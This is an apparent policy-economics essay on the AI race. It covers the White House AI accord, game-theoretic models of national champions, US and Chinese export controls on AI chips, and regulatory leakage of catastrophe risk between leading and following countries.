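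The White House Accord on Super Intelligence binds companies much more loosely. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Duball calls this approach self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

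In December the White House published a timetable. The companies have until December 31 to form their teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

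Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race because each lab can still decide how much capability research to do. The audits might lead labs to do more safety work, but the labs would then race harder. In the earlier case where every lab uses 25 percent of its compute for safety, capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent. It would be 4 percent if a common rule also limited the labs' speed. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still would not limit speed.

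This prediction covers only incentives, because Gan does not model how well the audits work. The audits could still be useful for a later rule. Under a common rule, a lab that secretly speeds up improves its odds of winning, so someone has to check how labs use their compute. A merger avoids that problem at home because the champion has no domestic rival.

Mergers and agreements between labs can both conflict with competition law. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that weighs the benefits of some joint ventures and industry standards against the harm to competition. Gan also cites a law firm's warning that the companies' regular meetings under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. A government-imposed speed limit would not depend on an agreement between rivals.

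Gan finds that open source could also slow labs to the pace a common rule would set. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. But in practice labs publish later and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they release.

A merged firm would still ignore harm to the public, and a common rule designed only to maximize the labs' profits would also leave it out. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that only making developers bear the cost of ruin can halt the race, and calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile. Bankruptcy law would limit this approach.

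### How many firms trade theory favors

Rent shifting is a different reason to want a champion, but it is often a reason to have more than one firm. In the earlier quantity example, one home firm and one foreign firm sell in a third country, and the home government gains by subsidizing its firm. Now suppose there are n identical home firms and m identical foreign ones. The price is still 100 minus total output, and each unit still costs 10 to make.

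Each firm does best by making a number of units equal to its profit per unit. If the home firms make H units in total, the profit per unit, before any home tax or subsidy, is therefore (90 − H)/(m + 1). The home country's payoff is its output times that profit:

H(90 − H)/(m + 1)

This is highest when H is 45, however many foreign firms there are. Without a tax or subsidy, the home firms make

H = 90n/(n + m + 1)

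This is less than 45 when n is less than m + 1, so the country gains from a subsidy only if it has fewer firms than the number of foreign firms plus one. If n equals m + 1, the best policy is to do nothing. If n is greater than m + 1, the government should tax its firms.

| Home firms facing one foreign firm | Output without policy | Payoff without policy | Best policy per unit | Payoff with best policy |
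|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 900 | Subsidy of 22.5 | 1,012.5 |
| Two | 45 | 1,012.5 | None | 1,012.5 |
| Three | 54 | 972 | Tax of 7.5 | 1,012.5 |

Home firms take sales from each other as well as from foreign firms. With two home firms, this competition raises output as much as the best subsidy to a single champion would, and with three it raises output too much. A country with two home firms therefore does as well as one with a perfectly subsidized champion, and its government does not have to work out the right subsidy.

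A foreign subsidy changes how much the home country can earn but not whether it should subsidize, tax or do nothing. Danger can change that choice. If each unit from any firm causes the home country 10 in expected harm, its best output falls from 45 to 40. The country should still subsidize if it has one firm, but it should now tax if it has two.

With three leading American labs and dozens of Chinese developers, the rule implies that Washington should subsidize its firms and Beijing should tax its own. But the rule assumes that firms are identical, and most Chinese developers are not at the frontier. It also assumes that firms compete on quantity and sell everything abroad. A government that cared about customers at home would have more reason to want high output, and so to keep several firms.

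### What a country loses by relying on one firm

Several labs can try ideas that a single lab would reject. If four labs each had an independent 30 percent chance of solving a safety problem, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76 percent. A national champion could pay four teams to work on it, but the same managers would choose all four approaches and could cancel the one that would have worked. Customers would also lose the benefits of competition, as airlines do in Baldwin and Krugman's simulation of a market without Airbus.

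A champion could also become harder to govern. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites research arguing that a dominant firm has more reason to seek political influence and more money to get it, and can then use that influence to protect its market position. A government would also find it harder to threaten its only leading lab with closure, because shutting down that lab's models would leave customers with few good alternatives. When Washington's order led Anthropic to turn off its two newest models in June 2026, the United States still had other leading labs. A flaw in a champion's models could also affect nearly everyone at once.

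A foreign government might respond by pooling its own labs' chips and researchers into a champion. In the contest example, this counts as restraint, because a merged firm puts in less effort than two separate ones. But if the aim of merging were to win, both governments would probably subsidize their champions, and development could end up faster than before.

### Proposals for a single national project

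Some proposals would put AGI development under direct government control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends ways to make such a project safer but takes no position on whether the United States should have one.

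The US president might be able to create a national champion with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the project took most of the available compute, private labs could no longer train frontier models, even if the government did not nationalize them. Experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

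Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting risk thresholds at which development must stop and giving a board of technical experts legal power to block new training. Staff would have protected ways to report danger, and separate teams would pursue different approaches to safety. The project would also develop ways to verify international limits on AI, and its leaders would keep the option of abandoning rapid development.

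A program designed to win a race might not keep that option. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. It also predicts that racing would take time and resources from safety research and encourage secrecy. In *Racing to Ruin*, secrecy about whether a rival has stopped helps keep a race going.

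Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest a different kind of public project that develops AGI cautiously alongside private companies. It could offer a safer way to reach AGI and encourage those companies to slow down. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is advancing a similar model. In Gan's calculations, though, restraining one of the three existing competitors achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule does. A cautious newcomer would add a developer without removing any, so it probably couldn't replace limits on the others.

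Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays by experts who think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. One model they propose is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

### Concentration by firm and by country

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms have an index of 2,500 (4 × 25²), and a monopoly has 10,000. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu calculates the index for each stage of the AI supply chain:

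| Stage | Index | Number of equal firms with the same index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

By this measure, AI models are one of the least concentrated parts of the industry. But the figure is based on where customers go, so it doesn't show which firms could build the next frontier model. A lab with few customers might be close to a breakthrough that a popular provider is years away from.

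Measured concentration is much higher when countries are counted instead of firms. Suppose five American labs each have 12 percent of a market and eight Chinese labs each have 5 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 920 for firms but 5,200 for countries, close to the 5,000 it would be for two equal players. The country figure would be a better guide to how many players have to agree if each government could enforce a common rule on its own labs, while the firm figure would be better if neither could.

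Akimitsu measures how concentrated the supply of some minerals is by country, and China dominates each of them. The concentration index is about 9,800 for gallium production, 8,649 for graphite processing, 8,100 for rare-earth processing and 6,241 for cobalt refining. Merging every American AI lab would not change these figures, and American antitrust law cannot break up a foreign supplier or a state's control of refining. Akimitsu finds that a higher price for one of these inputs would barely raise the price of the final product, because the input is a small part of its cost. The greater danger is losing the supply altogether, which is why governments use export controls and subsidies to compete for control of these stages.

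## Export controls and their effects on firms in both countries

An export control requires companies to get their government's permission before selling certain goods or technology abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep the most powerful AI chips from Chinese companies. In effect, the controls raise the price of computing power for Chinese AI developers, who can still get it by buying weaker chips, paying smugglers or renting it in other countries.

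The higher price slows the foreign developer but also gives it a reason to find methods that need less compute. Foreign chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought imports. The home country's chipmakers lose sales, while its AI developers face a weaker rival and may not have to try as hard.

### Doubling a rival's costs

In the contest between two firms for a prize worth 100, each firm paid 1 per unit of effort. Suppose an export control doubles the foreign firm's cost to 2, and some years later foreign chipmakers that grew without American competition lower it to 0.8.

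| | Foreign firm's cost per unit | Home effort | Foreign effort | Total effort | Home firm's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Control works | 2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% |
| Foreign chips mature | 0.8 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 55.6 | 44% |

While the control works, the foreign firm cuts its effort by more than half. The home firm also eases off slightly, because extra effort gains it less against a weaker rival. If the home firm had started well behind, it would instead try harder, since the control would bring the leader within reach, but total effort would still fall.

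Slowing the race doesn't always make it safer. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model of compute prices, with the same numbers as before, doubling only the foreign firm's price lowers the chance of disaster from 13.5 to about 12.9 percent if the safety-performance tradeoff is steep, but raises it from 19.6 to about 20.5 percent if the tradeoff is mild.

### What the comparison depends on

The control raises the home firm's chance of winning by 16.7 points at first and lowers it by 5.6 points later. If each period has a prize, the control does more harm than good only when the later prize matters more than three times as much as the earlier one. The same ratio applies to total effort. Someone who expects the decisive AI systems within a few years will therefore favor controls more than someone who expects decades of commercial rivalry.

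This calculation also attributes the whole fall in foreign costs to the control. If the foreign government would have built up its own chipmakers anyway, the cost would reach 0.8 with or without the control, and the home country would keep the early gain without the control worsening its later odds. If the control only brought the cheap chips forward by three years, it would worsen the home country's odds for those three years.

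The contest so far leaves out the home country's chipmaker. Suppose it sells compute to both firms at 1 per unit, of which 0.75 is profit, and the control ends its foreign sales. The foreign firm then pays other suppliers 2 per unit. The home state's payoff is the value of winning times its firm's chance of winning, plus the profit on foreign sales, minus the production cost of 0.25 for each unit the home firm uses.

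A state that values winning at 200 gets a payoff of 112.5 without the control, 127.8 while the control works, and 82.7 once the foreign firm has cheap chips of its own. The later loss is about twice the earlier gain, so the later period now needs to matter only about half as much as the earlier one to cancel the gain. For a state that values winning at 100, the control lowers the payoff immediately, from 62.5 to 61.1. However, the chipmaker loses nothing if it can sell the same chips to someone else at the same price, as it often can during a shortage.

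Better methods can also spread. If a foreign lab publishes a way to do the same work with half the compute, both firms' costs halve, to 0.5 for the home firm and 1 for the foreign one. The control still preserves the home firm's lead, since it wins two times out of three, but it no longer slows the race, because total effort doubles to 66.7.

### Four years of reversals

The United States imposed its first broad export controls on AI chips in October 2022. Later rules changed the performance limits, covered more chipmaking tools and restricted sales to many more Chinese companies, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay that opposes the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

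Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia it needed a license for the H20 as well. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. It still sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. In August the government let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but Nvidia had sold only about $60 million under the new licenses by early 2026.

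In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25 percent share. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) describes the conditions set by the rule that followed in January. The seller had to show that its exports would not reduce supply to American customers, the buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

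*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this kind of change could shrink the performance gap between unrestricted chips and those the controls allow from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. It also finds that performance on one common type of AI calculation doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the gap would shrink from about six and a half years of chip progress to about two and a half. But buyers can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, so the number of chips that reach China also matters.

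### The 25 percent share as an export tax

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Under the arrangement, chips bound for China go first to the United States, where the government charges a 25 percent tariff on arrival, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route. Nvidia's Jensen Huang described the charge to Congress as a fee for inspecting the technology. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports his testimony that Trump first proposed 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25, which Huang accepted.

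The charge works like an export tax because Nvidia pays it only on chips that go on to China. Suppose a chip costs 25 to make, Nvidia sells 75 of them at a price of 100, and each increase of 1 in the price loses one sale. If the government takes a quarter of the revenue, Nvidia does best by raising the price to 104.2 and selling 70.8. Its profit falls from 5,625 to 3,763, and the government collects 1,845. The United States as a whole earns almost as much as before, and Chinese buyers pay only 4 percent more, so a charge like this hardly slows Chinese AI.

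Trade theory gives little reason for the tax if the aim is national income. In the earlier quantity example, a country with two exporters facing one foreign rival did best with neither a tax nor a subsidy, and Nvidia and AMD facing Huawei roughly fit that case. A tax makes more sense if each sale does harm that the seller doesn't bear, such as strengthening a foreign military. The government would then base the rate on its estimate of that harm. Huang's account sounds more like haggling over a price. Collecting a quarter of each sale also gives the government a reason to approve more sales.

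### Chips licensed and chips delivered

On November 19, 2026, members of Congress published records of licenses to sell AI chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are now on a Defense Department list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some approved buyers only after they got their licenses.

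Nvidia shipped far fewer H200s to China than the nearly 580,000 it had licenses for. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 11, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that only "very few" had gone to China and Hong Kong. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in August. In the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. At the earlier price of about $27,000 each, that would be some 89,000 chips, or 15 percent of the number licensed. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why, though Beijing's own limits on purchases had already held back sales.

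The reported 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with these figures. At the same price, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's licensed sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the two figures measure different things.

### Renting chips abroad

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. BIS (2026) said that remote computing should not let anyone get around the limits on physical shipments. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which fits the earlier account of an administration divided over chip sales.

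Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a seller has needed a license since November 19 for advanced chips that it knows will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. This measure is based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's computing among several buildings.

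Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future chips. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model.

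In the contest model, the rule removes one of the foreign firm's cheaper alternatives. If the firm could still rent the same chips in Malaysia for a little more, a limit on shipments alone might have raised its cost only to 1.3, say, and the home firm's chance of winning would be 57 percent rather than 67. The rule also puts part of the cost on countries outside the race, because their data centers lose Chinese customers.

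### China's controls

The Chinese government restricts exports too. By May 2025 it had responded to the American measures by banning exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, according to The Cairo Review. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the government promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports.

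China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

These draft rules could slow the spread of Chinese methods, such as ways to train models on less compute, and they would let Beijing stop a Chinese company from moving its best technology abroad. Under a strict version, Chinese developers would also lose foreign business. The rules would not raise the price of compute for American labs. The mineral bans are closer to the American chip controls because they can raise the cost of making the hardware.

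Suppose each government could double the other firm's costs, and each valued winning at 200. Leaving out chipmakers' profits and the risk of disaster, the payoffs would be:

| | Foreign state: no control | Foreign state: control |
|---|---|---|
| Home state: no control | 75, 75 | 44.4, 111.1 |
| Home state: control | 111.1, 44.4 | 75, 75 |

As with subsidies, each state does better by imposing a control whatever the other does. Mutual subsidies left both states worse off, but mutual controls leave their payoffs unchanged and cut total effort from 50 to 25. If each unit of effort causes each state 0.2 in expected harm, mutual controls raise each state's payoff from 65 to 70. This is a rather optimistic picture of a trade war because it leaves out suppliers' lost sales and the cost of substitutes in both countries. Restrictions on rare earths also hurt carmakers and other companies outside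 the race.

### What the controls have done to innovation

Critics argue that lost sales leave American suppliers with less money for research. The Cairo Review puts the cost of the disruption at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to weaken research budgets for a decade. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after their Chinese customers became subject to export controls, and that the suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. Cuts in research are therefore plausible, but falling share prices and profits don't show that they happened.

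Nvidia does not seem short of money. Its $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China made up about 2 percent of its reported revenue for the quarter, which was $115.8 billion. Revenue had doubled in a year, and operating expenses, which include research, had grown by 57 percent. Buyers elsewhere have replaced Chinese ones. Other suppliers may have found Chinese buyers harder to replace, especially makers of chipmaking tools, which cannot rely as much on the worldwide surge in demand for AI chips.

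The effect on Chinese innovation is harder to judge. DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in late 2024 and early 2025, and critics of the controls took them as proof that Chinese companies could compete with less compute. Scarcity probably pushed Chinese labs to economize, but every lab saves money by using less compute, so some of their efficiency methods would have appeared anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued instead that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Both views could be right, since a shortage can make a company more efficient and still slow its progress.

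Chinese chips have improved. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on them, and DeepSeek announced in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Supply is a bigger problem than quality. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

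Chinese labs also describe a shortage. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But a company that wants Beijing to allow more imports has a reason to make its situation sound dire. Another sign of shortage is that the unofficial price of H200 servers has tripled, which would be unlikely if buyers had a cheaper Chinese equivalent. Beijing's import limits contributed to that increase, so it cannot be attributed to the American controls alone.

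This evidence suggests that the foreign firm's cost is still well above 1. It does not rule out a later fall to 0.8, because Huawei might need years to expand its production and the controls have been in place for only four.

### The case for controls

Advocates of controls argue that chips are the one important input that the United States can withhold and China can't yet replace in quantity. Some of the best evidence for this is that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s despite Beijing's support for domestic chips. If the next few years decide who leads in AI, delaying China now is worth losing a good deal of business later. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress in January that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to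 China* (2026).

Critics reply that the leading Chinese AI developers are civilian companies and that the controls make cooperation on safety impossible. The second claim now looks too strong, because Washington has taken steps toward an incident hotline with Beijing while keeping its controls. The Cairo Review also warns that a China cut off from Taiwanese chips might be more willing to act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes chips for China's American rivals. This danger is harder to dismiss. Even a small increase in the chance of war could outweigh all the payoffs in the contest, and none of the models here includes that risk.

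The effectiveness of export controls also depends on enforcement. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips. Smuggling weakens a control but does not make it useless, because smuggled chips usually cost more and come without the maker's support.

### The case for licensed sales

Nvidia defends the sales as a source of American jobs and, in the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*, describes the H200's buyers as commercial customers that the government has vetted. The two-period example supports a better argument. If Chinese labs can buy good American chips, Huawei has fewer customers, earns less and learns more slowly, so foreign costs reach 0.8 later or never. The United States can meanwhile keep its newest chips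 at home, as it does with the generations after the H200.

The argument that selling American chips to China slows Chinese chipmakers depends on Beijing allowing the purchases, but its import limits kept American firms from winning many customers from Huawei. If Beijing will build up its chipmakers whatever Washington does, each H200 sold helps a Chinese lab today without slowing those chipmakers.

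Supporters of chip sales could answer that Beijing wants independence partly because of the controls. That seems likely, but it is a stronger reason to have acted differently in 2022 than to sell now. Chinese buyers would hardly believe a promise of steady supply after what happened with the H20 and H200.

The licenses' conditions also work only if someone checks compliance. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia's general counsel knew of no checks on H200s after they reached China, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). Without such checks, licensing a sale to a vetted buyer does little to limit who uses the chip.

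Spencer and Brander pointed out that a subsidy changes a rival's behavior only if the rival believes it will last. Likewise, an offer to sell chips changes buyers' behavior only if they believe it will last. Chinese buyers who expect Washington to change its mind will invest in domestic chips even while they can buy American ones. Repeated reversals can therefore speed the arrival of cheap Chinese chips, which supporters of sales hope to delay, without causing the long slowdown that supporters of controls want in return.

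## When strict rules at home move risk abroad

A safety rule or levy raises the home firm's costs, whereas an export control raises a foreign firm's. Some of the risky activity that the rule or levy prevents at home may reappear in a country with weaker rules. The leakage rate is the rise in risky activity abroad divided by the fall at home. If a rule cuts activity at home by 10 units and activity abroad rises by 3, the rate is 30 percent. At 100 percent, the rule moves the activity abroad without reducing the total. A negative rate means foreign firms slow down too.

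Economists developed the idea for climate policy, because a carbon tax in one country can increase emissions in others. *Trade and the Environment* (Sturm 2003) surveys early simulations of this effect, with estimates ranging from about 5 percent to well over 50 percent. Nobody seems to have estimated a rate for AI.

The leakage rate measures activity and does not reflect how dangerous that activity is. If foreign labs are less careful and each unit of their activity is twice as dangerous as a unit at home, a domestic rule makes the world less safe once leakage exceeds 50 percent.

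### How activity moves

A company can move its offices and laboratories abroad. Sturm describes models in which a slightly stricter rule can cause a large, sudden relocation of firms. In another model, firms benefit from being near each other, so repealing the rule may not bring them back once they have left. AI labs also benefit from having researchers, investors and suppliers nearby, so they might be slow to leave but hard to win back.

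A company can move its computing work abroad without relocating. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers keep records on their largest AI customers, check what they are doing and cut off those that break the rules. They warn that many countries would have to adopt the scheme, or AI work could move to places with less oversight. Rules at home can also shift work abroad by changing prices. When one country taxes oil and burns less, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If a levy led American labs to buy fewer chips, chips would likewise become cheaper for everyone else allowed to buy them.

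When a home lab delays a product or raises its price, foreign firms can gain customers, who then help pay for foreign research. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, cite the view that users increasingly treat AI models as interchangeable and switch between them for cost and convenience. If that is right, a lab could lose many customers after even a short delay.

Foreign firms can also change their own speed, in either direction, when a home firm slows.

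The spread of knowledge can increase or reduce leakage. Researchers who leave a restricted lab take their expertise with them, but a lab that slows down also gives its rivals less to copy. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 had shown competitors that the approach worked. They also cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on. If foreign labs rely heavily on copying, a rule that slows the leader also slows them.

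### Why foreign firms may speed up or slow down

In the earlier quantity example, a home firm and a foreign firm each sell 30 units to a third country. If the home government imposes a levy of 15 per unit on its firm, the home firm cuts its output to 20. The cut raises the price, so the foreign firm increases its output to 35. The foreign firm therefore replaces 5 of the 10 units the home firm stopped selling, a leakage rate of 50 percent. The rate would be the same for a larger or smaller levy.

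In the contest for a prize, leakage can be negative. If a levy doubles the home firm's cost, its effort falls from 25 units to 11.1, as in the export-control example. The foreign firm's effort also falls, from 25 to 22.2, because extra effort gains less against a weaker rival. The foreign drop is a fifth of the home drop, so the leakage rate is minus 20 percent.

The leakage rate becomes positive if the home firm starts ahead. Suppose its costs are half the foreign firm's, so it puts in 44.4 units of effort and the foreign firm 22.2. A levy that removes this advantage brings both to 25. The foreign firm tries harder because the contest is now even, and leakage is 14 percent. A higher levy that made the home firm's costs twice the foreign firm's would return foreign effort to 22.2.

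To predict leakage, a government therefore has to know whether its labs are mainly selling a product or racing for a prize, and whether they are ahead. American labs do both and lead their Chinese rivals, so some leakage seems likely. In these examples, though, foreign firms never fully offset the reduction at home.

### A leader that slows while its rival races

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* adds time and the spread of knowledge. The follower country starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by copying. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

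Gan works backward to the 81 percent from the two time spans, which are judgments by the AI Futures Project. In a simplified version where the follower's own research has a constant speed, the catch-up time divided by the original lead is

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the catch-up time to be twice the lead, u must be about 3.9, so 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12 months, only 58 percent would come from copying.

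A leader that slows without stopping can stay ahead if it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's main scenario, this takes only about 0.86 percent of the leader's compute, compared with the 50 percent its labs use for capability research at full speed. But the common rule that was best for three domestic labs allows 0.06 percent, so the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

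The leader can stay ahead without keeping the world safe. In Gan's model, some rules for the leader's labs make a catastrophe more likely, even though slowing the leader never speeds up the follower. The table compares several rules for the case where the follower races. Leakage here means the rise in the chance that a catastrophe starts in the follower's labs, divided by the fall in the chance that one starts in the leader's.

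| Rule for the leader's labs | Starts with leader | Starts with follower | Total chance | Approximate leakage of risk | Total if danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | – | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with more safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | −6% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 32% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 41% | 16% | 57% | 12% | 99% |
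| Research only with older models | 51% | 36% | 87% | 140% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 190% | 99% |

The last two rules would make the leader safer if it had no rival. Requiring labs to do their research with models that are some months old would lower the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent, and slowing labs just enough to stay under a monthly risk limit would lower it to 65 percent. But both rules cause most of their delay near the end of development. At full speed, the second half of the capability gains takes only about 3 of the 18 months but accounts for three quarters of the danger. Extending that period gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems, and the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

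Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period, so labs do more of the safety research while models are still weak. But the delay can still be too long. Cutting the capability share from 5 to 0.85 percent, while keeping 25 percent for safety, raises the total chance of disaster from 41 to 67 percent, because the follower has much longer to cause one.

The first four columns of figures assume that both countries become safe as soon as either finishes development, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. If the danger instead continues until both finish, as in the last column, neither of the two harmful rules raises the total, but the helpful rules achieve much less. The model also fixes the follower's research and safety plans, so its government and firms never respond.

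A leader can't pause for more than 12 months without being overtaken. If both countries paused for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 7 percent, provided the danger ended when the first country finished. A country acting alone could gain some time by protecting its labs' methods. If copying were half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months and lower the total chance of catastrophe to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, would allow a pause of 13.4 months and lower that chance to 24 percent.

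### Governments that choose weak rules

Leakage can occur even if foreign rules don't change. Governments may also weaken their own rules to help their firms, even when no harm crosses a border. Barrett (1994) explains why in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*. The basic model has the same set-up as the quantity example, except that production causes pollution that harms only the producing country. Each government can regulate pollution but cannot subsidize exports, so it sets a weak standard, under which preventing one more unit of pollution would cost less than the harm that unit does.

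The quantity example shows this when a levy replaces Barrett's standards. Suppose each unit causes 20 of harm in the country that makes it, so a levy of 20 would match the harm. If the foreign firm pays no levy, the home government does best by charging only 7.5, because a lower levy wins sales from the foreign firm. When both governments choose their best levy, each charges 6 and each country's payoff is 392. If both charged the full 20, each country would get 544, but either could then raise its payoff to 612.5 by cutting its levy to 2.5.

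This race to the bottom depends on how firms compete. In the earlier price example, with the same harm of 20 and no foreign levy, the home government's best levy is 45, because the levy leads both firms to raise their prices. Barrett likewise finds that governments can prefer rules that are too strict. Sturm also reports that the best policy is stricter when there are more domestic firms. In the quantity example with one foreign firm, the best levy is 7.5 for one home firm, 20 for two and 24.2 for three. A country with several competing labs therefore has less reason to weaken its rules than one with a national champion.

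Barrett also finds that a weak standard is a less efficient way to help a firm compete than a subsidy for exports or research. A government that wants its AI labs to win could therefore subsidize them and keep its safety rules, although a foreign government might respond with its own subsidy.

Fear of leakage can lead governments to weaken their rules even if they don't want to capture foreign profits. *Strategic Environmental Policy Under Free Trade with Transboundary Pollution* models two countries that do this when firms can trade pollution permits internationally, unless the pollution harms everyone equally. They don't weaken their rules when each country sets a fixed quota. One likely reason is that a country already at its quota can't pollute more when its neighbor becomes stricter. Enforceable national limits on AI training could block leakage in the same way.

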